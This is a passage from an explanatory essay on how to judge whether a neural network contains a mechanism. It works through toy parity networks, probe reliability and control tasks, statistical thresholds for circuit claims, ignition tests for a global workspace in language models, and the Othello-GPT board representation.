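In 2000 the philosophers of science Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, drawing on how biologists explain things, defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this philosophical tradition explains what is "mechanistic" about mechanistic interpretability, because researchers in the field want to know which organised parts cause a behaviour.

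Both STEPWISE and LIST contain a mechanism for parity under this definition. The entities in LIST are the detectors and the output unit, and its activities are matching and adding, in that order. LIST's mechanism is different from STEPWISE's, so it would be wrong to report that LIST has no mechanism merely because V is absent from it.

Craver later proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if it meets two conditions:

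- changing what the part does changes what the whole system does;
- changing what the whole system does changes what the part does.

In neuroscience, researchers damage or stimulate a brain region and see whether a rat can still find its way through a maze. They also check whether the region becomes active when the rat runs through the maze. Each experiment can rule out something that the other would wrongly count as part of the navigation system. A rat can't navigate if its heart stops, but that doesn't make the heart part of its navigation system. A region might also become active during every run without contributing to navigation.

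LIST WITH COPIES contains idle parts of that kind. Its three copies change whenever the input changes, but setting them to any values leaves the output the same, so they are not part of the mechanism. Testing whether a unit affects the output therefore excludes exactly the units that allowed a linear probe to read V perfectly. The four detectors pass both tests, since they respond to the input and affect the output.

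Redundancy can make the test miss a mechanism. Suppose two units both hold V and the next step uses the larger of their values. Turning off either unit alone changes nothing, though the network depends on the pair, so an analyst who tested the units one at a time would wrongly exclude both. Turning them off together would reveal the dependence, but a large network has far too many pairs and larger groups to test them all.

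In 2016, Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a more theoretical objection to the second condition. On the standard account of causal experiments, a clean intervention on one thing affects another only through the first. But a whole system consists of its parts, so an intervention that changes a rat's navigation must at the same time change the brain activity that makes up the navigation, not change it afterwards as an effect. Such an intervention is never clean, so strictly speaking nothing can meet the condition.

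Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich revised the account in 2021. They treat the experiment with the running rat as an intervention on the mechanism's input. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between the input and the output. Experiments that change the input test whether it affects the part, and experiments that change the part test whether it affects the output. This version suits neural networks because an analyst can set any input and any activation directly. It gives the same results as the original account for the copies and the detectors.

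The test identifies the working parts, but it too leaves open which variable they compute. Each detector in LIST lies between input and output, and so does the unit for V in STEPWISE.

### What a state is about

Williams and colleagues recommend separating the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that carries it, from its *content*, what that state represents. The vehicle for the content "x1 and x2 differ" is a single unit in STEPWISE and a relation between two units, s and t, in MASKED.

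*Representation in large language models* (2025) reports three conditions that Jacqueline Harding set out in 2023 for a pattern of activations in a language model to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

**Information.** Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, express the information condition as mutual information. For our variable this is

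I(h; V) = H(V) − H(V | h)

where H(V) is the uncertainty about V beforehand and H(V | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the internal state h. In our task V is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(V) is one bit. STEPWISE, SPREAD, MASKED and LIST WITH COPIES all carry the full bit. LIST carries half a bit, because its detectors settle V on half of the inputs and leave it open on the rest.

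Information in this sense is a form of correlation. It doesn't depend on how hard it is to extract or on whether anything in the network responds to it, so MASKED and LIST WITH COPIES both get the maximum score.

The network does nothing with the copies, so the extra half-bit they provide fails the use condition. LIST without the copies is a less clear case. Its detectors carry half a bit of information about V, and the output depends entirely on them, so one might conclude that the network uses information about V.

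LIST uses the detectors, but not as a record of V. If it did, we could change its internal state in a way that amounted to setting V to 1. According to the algorithm, setting V to 1 on input 000 should make the output 1, because x3 is 0. On input 101, V is already 1, so the output should stay at 0. But we have seen that these two inputs leave LIST in the same hidden state. Any change we make to that state will therefore give the same output for both inputs, and one of them will be wrong. In STEPWISE, setting one unit to 1 gives the predicted output on all eight inputs.

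**Possible misrepresentation.** Unlike a mere correlation, a representation can be mistaken. Suppose V is x1 XOR x2, and a network has a unit u that is 1 when x1 or x2 or both are 1. Then u agrees with V on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on 110 and 111. We could say that u represents V and is wrong on those two inputs, or that it represents "at least one of x1 and x2 is 1" and is never wrong. The correlation between u and V is the same under both readings. But if the network is supposed to compute parity and outputs u XOR x3, it gives the wrong answer on exactly those two inputs. Treating u as a faulty record of V explains these errors.

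A network that always answers correctly makes no such mistakes, so an analyst has to create them. If we set the V unit in STEPWISE to 1 on input 000, the network outputs 1, which would be right if x1 and x2 differed. If we switch on LIST's detector for 100 on the same input, the network also outputs 1, but that detector is normally active only on input 100. So the detector can misrepresent too, by indicating that the input is 100 when it is 000.

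*Representation in large language models* has an information condition nearly identical to Harding's but rejects her misrepresentation condition. Harding includes that condition because she thinks, like the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. This objection has some merit, since a system can represent the facts correctly and still fail because a later step is faulty. For example, a language model may output the wrong value although the right one is readable in its final layer. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because setting V to a false value and checking whether the output follows tests both use and the possibility of error.

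### The case for asking less

Some philosophers and researchers think these conditions are too strict. In their view, a mechanism is present if describing the system as having it lets us predict and control the system well, and there is no further fact to discover. We can call this the deflationary position.

Much of the thinking about what it means for a mechanism to be present goes back to Daniel Dennett's 1991 work on "real patterns". Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, follows Dennett in calling a pattern in some data real if a finite description is shorter than a full list of the data and supports predictions that are materially better than chance. For example, a full list for parity over 30 bits has more than a billion rows, but the rule "start at 0 and switch at every 1" fits on one line and predicts all of them.

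This position has a lot in its favour. Many quantities in science belong to a whole system rather than to any single part. No molecule in a gas has a temperature, but we accept that the gas does because temperature explains how gases behave when we heat or squeeze them. Suppose someone agrees that a description predicts everything a system will do, including how it responds to tampering, but still denies that the mechanism is there. They have to say what evidence could support the denial, and it is hard to think of any.

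Williams and colleagues also argue that researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best choice depends on the purpose. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists likewise study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level of description as the real one. On this view, researchers don't need to settle whether clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm in some absolute sense.

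If "predict" covers only outputs, the position has the same flaw as the argument from behaviour. V would be equally present in STEPWISE and LIST, because the stepwise algorithm predicts the outputs of both.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe two circuits that show the same thing with nothing but logic gates. Both take four bits, A1 to A4, and both use a gate called XNOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs match. The first circuit computes

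B1 = A1 XNOR A2, B2 = A3 XNOR A4, C = B1 XNOR B2

and outputs C. The second circuit has an intermediate variable D1 that equals A1 XNOR A2, just as B1 does. But its other intermediate variable, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output simply copies D2.

The two circuits agree on all 16 inputs, and B1 and D1 always have the same value. If all four bits are 0, then B1, B2 and D1 are 1 and both circuits output 1. If we then force B1 to 0, the first circuit compares 0 with 1 and outputs 0. If we instead force D1 to 0 in the second circuit, the output remains 1, because nothing reads D1. Two descriptions that predict normal operation equally well therefore give different predictions under these changes, and only one of them is right for each circuit.

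A defender of the deflationary position can reply that prediction was always meant to include predictions about interventions, and Williams and colleagues do include them. This reply works, but accepting it removes most of what made the position deflationary. If a description has to predict what happens when we set V to each of its values, on every input, then the network has to carry V and use it. The position was supposed to relax those two conditions.

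Geiger and colleagues also show that the difference between the two circuits depends on which interventions we allow. The second circuit can be turned into the first by a one-to-one recoding of its variables, in which D1 becomes B1 and D1 XNOR D2 becomes B2. But to imitate forcing B1 to 0, we would have to set D1 to 0 and also rewire D2 so that it computes 0 XNOR (A3 XNOR A4). An analyst who allows this is doing much more than changing a value, and has supplied part of the computation. Philosophers had earlier met an extreme form of this problem, when critics showed that almost anything implements almost any computation if there are no limits on how one matches physical states to computational ones. David Chalmers answered by requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to match as well.

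In direct contrast to the deflationary position, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations at each layer. The stepwise algorithm is only behaviourally faithful to LIST. This distinction is right, but we should apply "closely match" carefully, because in SPREAD neither a nor b looks much like V, and only their sum matches it.

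They also argue that this internal explanation is unique. That is harder to accept, because Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms that both passed intervention tests on one small network. A reasonable middle position is that we choose which variable to ask about, and at what level of detail, according to our purposes. Once we have fixed these and decided which interventions count, the results of the interventions do not depend on our purposes.

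### Five criteria

We also have to specify the range of inputs. Suppose we test LIST only on the four inputs with x3 = 0. The correct output is then V. The detectors for 100 and 010 add up to V, so a linear probe can read it perfectly. We can also set V to 1, by replacing the hidden state with the one from 100, and get the predicted output every time. LIST therefore passes both the information test and the use test on these inputs, although it fails them on the full set. A variable that coincides with the output, or with something else the network needs, will look present merely because of that match.

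A mechanism that computes and uses V is present in a network, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that it meets these criteria:

- **Information.** Some part of the internal state, possibly spread over many units, determines the value of V or comes close to it.
- **Use.** If we change that state so that it stands for a different value of V, and leave the rest alone, the output becomes what the algorithm gives for the new value.
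- **Common cause.** The same state does this work for all the inputs that share a value of V, so that damage to it affects them as a family.
- **Room for error.** The state can stand for the wrong value, and the output then goes wrong in the way that this particular mistake predicts.
- **Generality.** All of this holds across the whole range, and the range includes inputs on which V differs from the output and from other variables that could be mistaken for it.

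Most null results concern only the information criterion. Failing the use or common-cause criterion would count against the mechanism even if a better probe later found the director in Llama 3. An analyst can therefore support a claim of absence with positive evidence of a different mechanism, as well as with failed searches. For example, an intervention might damage the network's answer about one film without damaging its answers about others by the same director.

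## What a threshold adds to a measurement

The five criteria allow a mechanism to be present to a degree, but analysts and auditors often have to answer yes or no, so they need a threshold to turn a score into an answer. An analyst can choose one, for instance by calling V present if a probe reads it with more than 90% accuracy. Nothing in the network changes at 90%, and a colleague who preferred 85% would not be making a mistake. Alternatively, a theory can predict that the system itself has a threshold, a point at which its internal state changes abruptly. An experiment could show that prediction to be false.

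If an analyst chose the threshold, the value of a null result depends on how often the measure would cross that threshold if the mechanism were present. Failure to cross a threshold that a theory predicted can count against the theory.

### How much a null result is worth

A measure's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it crosses its threshold when the mechanism is present. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it does so when the mechanism is absent. If p is the probability we gave the mechanism before testing, Bayes' rule gives its probability after a null result:

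P(present | no crossing) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose we test 200 networks, 100 with the mechanism and 100 without, so p is 0.5. If the false-alarm rate is 0.05, 95 of the networks without the mechanism give a null result. If sensitivity is 0.95, only 5 of the networks with the mechanism also give a null result, so a network with that result has a 5% chance of having the mechanism (5 out of 100). If sensitivity is 0.40, 60 of them give a null result, and the same result leaves a chance of about 39% (60 out of 155).

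The probability after a null result also depends on the starting probability. If we had good reason to think the mechanism was 90% likely to be present, a null result would leave it 32% likely at the higher sensitivity and 85% likely at the lower one.

Sensitivity is hard to know because it depends on how networks store the variable. With a threshold of 90% accuracy, a linear probe detects V in STEPWISE and SPREAD but not in MASKED. If 40% of the networks that compute V stored it as STEPWISE or SPREAD does, and the rest stored it as MASKED does, the probe's sensitivity would be 0.40. More data would not raise it, because the probe would still miss every network that stores V as MASKED does. Nobody knows these proportions for trained language models, though researchers can learn something about them by planting known mechanisms and checking how many a measure finds.

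The choice of threshold τ also affects sensitivity. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for networks without the mechanism and 2 for networks with it. If a network is equally likely to have or lack the mechanism before testing, two possible thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold τ | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Chance of presence after a crossing | Chance of presence after no crossing |
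|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 93% | 28% |
| 0.36 | 36% | 95% | 72% | 7% |

The higher threshold suits a researcher who wants to avoid claiming a mechanism that isn't there. An auditor who wants to report that a mechanism is absent needs the lower one, because with the higher threshold they will report many networks as lacking a mechanism they have.

### Variables signalled by a fall

Some measures have low sensitivity because they detect only rises in activation. Suppose we rebuild STEPWISE so that its first unit holds 1 − V, and adjust the output step to match. An analyst searching for units that become more active when x1 and x2 differ would find none, because this unit falls from 1 to 0. Ablation could mislead too, since setting the unit to zero fixes V at 1. A linear probe can still recover V perfectly by giving the unit a negative weight.

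Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study this pattern in image classifiers and call it an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a detector of the concept and another input that keeps the neuron active when the concept is absent. They trained a tiny network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one, and one of its outputs developed this arrangement. They then applied two standard explanation methods, one that highlights the influential parts of an image and one that finds the most activating patches. Both picked out only the red and blue pixels that kept the output active, so neither revealed that the output depended on the absence of green.

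They then tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each channel in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the classifier VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. Random patches had little effect, so the large fall was not just a result of covering part of the image. In several examples, features of one dog breed suppressed a channel that responded to a similar breed.

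Overlooking what a model infers from a feature's absence can make the model seem less reliant on that feature than it is. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on images of skin lesions in which every benign example contained a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalised the model for using the patch as a reason to answer "benign". This raised average accuracy on test images without patches from 51% to 77%. But when the researchers put patches on malignant images, the corrected model recognised only 17% of them, because it still took the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised the figure only to 43%.

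These experiments cover only image classifiers, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any network with negative weights. An analyst can account for this by counting large falls in the score as well as large rises. In the normal-distribution example, the analyst must then raise the threshold from 1.64 to 1.96 to keep false alarms at 5%. Sensitivity to variables that raise the score drops from 64% to 52%, while sensitivity to variables that lower it rises from almost zero to 52%. If a unit's activation function turns every negative value into zero, the analyst should also read the unit's value before that function, because afterwards a strongly suppressed unit looks the same as an idle one.

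### When the threshold decides the size of a circuit

Thresholds cause further trouble when an analyst first searches many candidates and then reports the best. He and colleagues study claims of this kind, such as "three attention heads carry the answer". They patch a set S of components with its activations from a different input, called the donor, and check whether the output becomes the one that the donor calls for. The share of successes is μ_S. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds the threshold:

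M_τ = min{ |S| : μ_S > τ }

The 30 recurrent parity networks were all fully accurate and had six hidden units each. At τ = 0.9, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

They also compared six language models that share the GPT-2 small architecture. OpenAI released one, and another group trained the other five with a single recipe, changing only the random seed. Each model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that appears only once. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The table gives the success rates of the best sets of heads and the circuit sizes that follow from them.

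| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at τ = 0.9 | Size at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The five seed models all have circuits of two heads at a threshold of τ = 0.9, but two of these same models need three heads at τ = 0.95. The difference between OpenAI's model and the other five is more robust, because any threshold from 0.48 to 0.9 gives three heads for OpenAI's model and two for the rest. Reporting the range of thresholds over which a verdict holds would show readers how much a difference depends on the choice of threshold.

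The same thing happens during training. In one recurrent network, the circuit size fell from four units to three when the best three-unit set crossed 90%, while the network's accuracy was 100% before and after. In one of the language models, the size at τ = 0.95 went from two heads to three and back over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. The reported size changes by a whole head when the success rate crosses the threshold, however little the rate has moved, so a change in size does not by itself show that the model has reorganised itself.

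Analysts usually estimate a set's success rate from a sample of prompts, so the estimate may fall on the wrong side of the threshold. For a set that succeeds 90% of the time, the typical sampling error is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 0.7 points with 2,000. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if a set's true success rate is half as far from the threshold, analysts need about four times as many prompts to tell which side it is on with the same confidence.

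He and colleagues needed many more interventions when a score was close to the threshold. Their procedure keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough, and has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a false claim. To establish that two heads suffice at τ = 0.9, it typically took 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair is 7.5 points above the threshold, and 72,728 for seed 343, whose best pair is 0.5 points above.

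The usual practice is to test all the candidates on one batch of prompts and compare the best result with the threshold. When He and colleagues tried this on claims that were false by half a percentage point, it accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own procedure accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 trials. Choosing the best of many candidates adds to the usual practice's errors, because some candidates will do better than their true rate by luck. An analyst who assumes that the usual practice has a false-alarm rate of 5% may therefore greatly underestimate it.

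He and colleagues show that establishing a claim takes, on average, at least log(1/α)/D trials, where α is the accepted risk of error and D is the evidence per trial that separates the network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. They built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that have the same output probabilities for every input, so D is zero when only inputs and outputs are recorded. Recording a single interior unit tells the two networks apart with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

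The work needed to establish a claim depends partly on the claim's form. An analyst can show that some set of three heads suffices by finding one such set, but showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out each individual head and every pair.

He and colleagues counted the interventions needed to show that a set of attention heads is sufficient and to rule out smaller sets. They tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, a language model with 336 attention heads, on recalling a country's capital. Showing that three heads suffice at τ = 0.9 took 100 interventions. Ruling out all the single heads took 800, and ruling out all 56,280 pairs took 114,148, or about two per pair. Two are often enough because a pair that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time.

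Tests across 16 combinations of model and task confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some small set of heads suffices, and all 118 claims that no single head, or no pair, does. In three Qwen models that all recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, the smallest circuits had exactly three, two and three heads, in order of model size.

The claim "V is absent" takes many tests to confirm, because it rules out every set of components. It is also much broader than the claims He and colleagues confirmed, which cover only one or two attention heads at the last token. To go further, they would have to check up to 10²⁶ sets in some of their models. Nobody could test that many one by one, so a case for absence has to rest on something other than a complete search.

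### Sharp scores from gradual change

A chosen threshold can also make gradual change look sudden. A 2023 debate concerned "emergent abilities", tasks on which language models seemed to go abruptly from failure to success as they grew. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) recounts how Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many of these jumps were artefacts of the metric.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability q gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰.

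| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left-hand column shows steady improvement throughout, though someone who looked only at the right-hand column might say that the ability was missing at 70% and appeared around 90%. A jump in a score is therefore not enough to show that a mechanism has suddenly appeared, even when the score is accurate. To claim that something inside the network changes abruptly, a researcher needs a theory of what changes and a measurement of the internal state.

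### Ignition in the global workspace

Global neuronal workspace theory proposes a threshold for awareness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the transition ignition. When a stimulus is strong enough to reach awareness, brain activity changes suddenly after about 250 milliseconds, amplifies itself and settles into a sustained state across many regions. A weaker stimulus produces only a brief wave of activity in specialised circuits. At the threshold strength, the same stimulus can produce either outcome, so the responses over many trials form two clusters, or a bimodal distribution.

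Rahbar writes the chance of ignition as

P(ignition | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s − s₀)))

where s now stands for the strength of the stimulus, s₀ is the strength at which ignition is as likely as not, and β sets how steeply the chance rises. Here s₀ belongs to the brain, whereas the τ of the earlier examples belongs to the analyst. The theory also predicts more than a steep curve. An average response of one half could come from ten trials at half strength, or from five at full strength and five at zero. Only the second pattern fits ignition, so a test has to look at single trials and not just their average.

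Dehaene and Naccache were commenting on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). Gurnee's team at Anthropic used a new tool called the Jacobian lens to find internal states that a model is ready to put into words. They report that these states, which they call the J-space, play several of the roles that global workspace theory gives to the workspace, including multi-step reasoning. They also found some competition for entry, but say it is unclear whether this resembles the sharp ignition seen in brains.

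Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory and welcome the findings overall, likewise judge that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They propose showing a model the same image at several levels of contrast. If the model ignites, the J-space should switch on abruptly at some level, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily with contrast. They suggest that an even better test would be to present images exactly at the threshold and check whether the responses across runs form two clusters. Since a workspace has limited room, holding one concept in it should also make it harder for another to enter.

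When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous evidence, its early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the J-space quickly moved to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. Asking the model to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic made it moderately worse at the arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache, who had already written their first draft when these results arrived, take them as signs of limited capacity but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

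The result on ambiguity is suggestive, but it does not replace the contrast experiment. It shows the model settling on one of two interpretations that each had some support, whereas ignition is about whether a single weak stimulus gets into the workspace at all. A sudden change from one layer to the next is also different from a sudden change as the stimulus gets stronger.

Rahbar's own measure has this second problem. He trained linear probes at every layer of 12 language models and scored ignition by how steeply the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. Transformers scored higher on average than models without attention. But 23% of the fitted curves reached the maximum steepness the method allowed, and the results did not support his prediction that stronger inputs would give steeper curves. The accuracy at each layer is also an average over many inputs, so it could rise gradually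 even if ignition was abrupt for every input but happened at different layers for different inputs.

Looking for two clusters across runs is also difficult because a network, unlike a brain, responds the same way each time it receives the same input. An experimenter therefore has to vary the inputs, and that variation can itself create clusters. Suppose a model needs about two clues to recognise one concept and about eight to recognise another. Given five clues, it responds strongly to the first concept and weakly to the second. The responses form two clusters even if the response to each concept rises smoothly with the number of clues. The gap in Khandelwal and Pavlick's scores could arise in a similar way, because it comes from comparing different questions.

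Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, measured how often a test for ignition wrongly indicates two states when responses vary smoothly. He took the statistical models from a published test of ignition in human brain recordings and applied them unchanged to simulated data of the kind a language model would produce. In 12,000 datasets where every response varied smoothly, the test gave 989 false positives. In the setting where items differed most in the strength they needed, it gave 651 in 1,000 datasets. With that false-positive rate and even starting odds, a positive result would make ignition only about 61% likely, even if the test never missed a real case.

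His adapted version of the test found two states in none of the 12,000 smooth datasets and in 599 of the 600 datasets that had two. Those 600 were easy cases, and the uncertainty intervals were too narrow in half of the settings with smooth data, so the test is not yet ready for confirmatory use. He has not published confirmatory results from a real language model. If the intervals can be fixed and sensitivity stays high in harder cases, a null result from the test would be informative.

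If someone then ran the contrast experiment with a sensitive measure and found that the J-space filled up gradually, that would count against ignition in the model, and so against the mechanism that Dehaene and Naccache describe, in which a content enters the workspace fully or not at all. It would not show that the model fails to compute the content, or that other parts of the model cannot use it. A network could gradually make a content more widely available as the evidence for it grows.

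Supporters of the theory might also respond that ignition is a sign of a workspace in brains but is not required of every workspace. The theory does not clearly settle this. Kanai (2026) points out in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* that the theory gives no formal criterion for identifying the mechanism that provides access. Its supporters would need to say before the experiment whether a workspace without ignition still counts as one, because otherwise they could keep the theory whatever the result.

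## When probes and lenses find nothing

Every probe or lens relies on an assumption about how a network stores the variable, and is less likely to detect the variable if that assumption is wrong. In one well-known case, researchers made a failed probe succeed by changing only the labels.

### Training and scoring a probe

Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations held such things as a word's syntactic category or the length of a sentence. The steps are:

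1. Choose the variable V and label a set of inputs with its values.
2. Run the network on each input and record the internal state h at one layer and token position.
3. Set some of these states aside for testing.
4. Choose a family of functions and fit one of them to the remaining states, so that it predicts V from h.
5. Count how often the fitted probe is right on the test states, and compare this with always guessing the commonest value.

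The network itself stays fixed throughout. If V is 0 or 1, a linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a single number, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that V is 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels.

The final score depends on the network and on four choices, one of which is the *family* of functions the probe is chosen from. A linear probe can only separate the two values of V with a flat boundary, so it scores 75% on MASKED, while a more flexible probe scores 100%.

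A probe's result also depends on how we label the data. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models place the seven days of the week roughly evenly around a circle. Suppose a layer spaces them exactly evenly. If we label the days as seven categories, a linear probe on the circle's two coordinates can identify every day. If we instead number them from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday and fit a linear regression, it explains only 66% of the variation, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale.

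The probe also needs enough *data*. The residual stream of a medium-sized language model may hold 4,096 numbers at each position. With 4,000 training examples, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly. It may then do badly on the test states even if V has a clear direction of its own, and more examples could fix this.

The last choice is the *layer*. In an ideal pizza network, a linear regression recovers none of the sum just after attention, but can recover it from the output of the MLP that follows.

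### Checking a success

Most work on the reliability of probes has dealt with false positives. The best-known safeguard is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels were random, a probe could predict them well only by memorising which label went with each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When they probed an older language model, ELMo, for parts of speech, a linear probe and a small neural network probe both scored about 97%, but the linear probe's selectivity was about 26 points and the neural network probe's was under 5.

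We can do the same with the parity networks. There are 256 ways to label the eight inputs with zeros and ones, and the table gives the best possible accuracy averaged over all of them.

| Hidden layer and probe | Accuracy on V | Average accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPWISE, linear | 100% | about 75% | 25 points |
| MASKED, unrestricted | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| LIST, unrestricted | 75% | 84% | −9 points |
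| LIST WITH COPIES, linear | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The linear probe scored perfectly on LIST WITH COPIES even though that network never computes V, and the control task shows why this score was misleading. With the seven units there, a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of the eight inputs, so its success with V is not evidence that the network computes V. STEPWISE and MASKED merge inputs that have the same values of V and x3. A random labelling often gives merged inputs different labels, and then no probe can reproduce it fully.

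Voita and Titov proposed another safeguard in 2020, based on description length. They measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender and receiver both train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next ones. Suppose 1,000 labels have two equally common values, so sending them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If the probe reaches 95% accuracy after 50 examples, the total is about 322 bits. If it needs 800 examples, the total is about 857 bits. The final accuracy is 95% in both cases, but the labels are much easier to extract from the activations in the first.

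Researchers also train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. This copy has learned nothing, but its activations still retain much of the information in the input, so the probe's score on it is a baseline for what the probe can compute on its own.

Failing these checks doesn't establish that a mechanism is absent. If we added copies of all three bits to STEPWISE, an unrestricted decoder would score 100% on both V and every random labelling. Its selectivity would be zero, although the network would still compute V and use it.

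### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, with no rules or board states included. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

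The obvious way to find legal moves is to keep track of the board, so the internal variables here are the contents of the 64 squares. The researchers trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% when the network had random weights.

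The researchers then changed the activations until the nonlinear probe read a different board, and checked whether the network's predictions were legal on that board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The network was therefore using the information the probe had found, and it seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg tried linear probes again on the same network. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it did not, instead of "black" or "white". The error rate fell below 1% in the best layers.

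A linear probe fails here for the same reason it fails on MASKED. Let b be 1 if a disc is black, t be 1 if black moves next, and m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player who moves next. Then m is 1 exactly when b and t match, so b is 1 exactly when m and t match. The network stores m along a direction. To recover b, a probe has to check whether m and t are equal, which no weighted sum can do but a probe with a hidden layer can.

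This also explains why the linear probes partly succeeded. An empty square is empty under both sets of labels, so a linear probe can always detect it. On average over a game, slightly more than half the squares are full. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about a quarter of squares, which is close to the error rate the researchers found.

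An analyst who stopped after the first linear probes might have reported that the network did not represent the board. One who stopped after the nonlinear probes could reasonably have concluded that it represented the board in a complicated code. The code was simple, but people had labelled the discs by colour, as is natural for someone watching the game, while the network records whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. This lets it use the same rules to predict moves for both sides.

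Finding the board did not settle how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reports that the network works out the squares with many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the nearby squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the squares along that row towards "theirs". The rule does not carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a single compact procedure for updating the board, but they thought it probably had only the local rules. So this network contains the board but may well lack a general rule for flipping discs.

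### Variables stored by size

The Othello network did represent the board linearly, but in 2024 Csordás, Potts and colleagues found a case where no such relabelling would help. They trained recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. The larger networks stored the tokens along separate directions. The smallest ones used the same directions for every position and distinguished the positions by giving each a different scale.

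A single number is enough to show what this does to a probe. Suppose a unit stores three bits as

h = 4x1 + 2x2 + x3

so that every combination of bits gives a different whole number from 0 to 7. If all eight are equally likely, a single cut-off on h reads x1 with 100% accuracy, x2 with 75% and x3 with 62.5%. But all three bits are there. To get them, we check whether h is at least 4 and subtract 4 if it is, then check whether what remains is at least 2, and so on. Each bit becomes readable once we have removed the larger ones. The researchers called such a code an onion because a reader has to peel it in layers. They supported the description by learning the scale for each position and using it to predict and change individual tokens.

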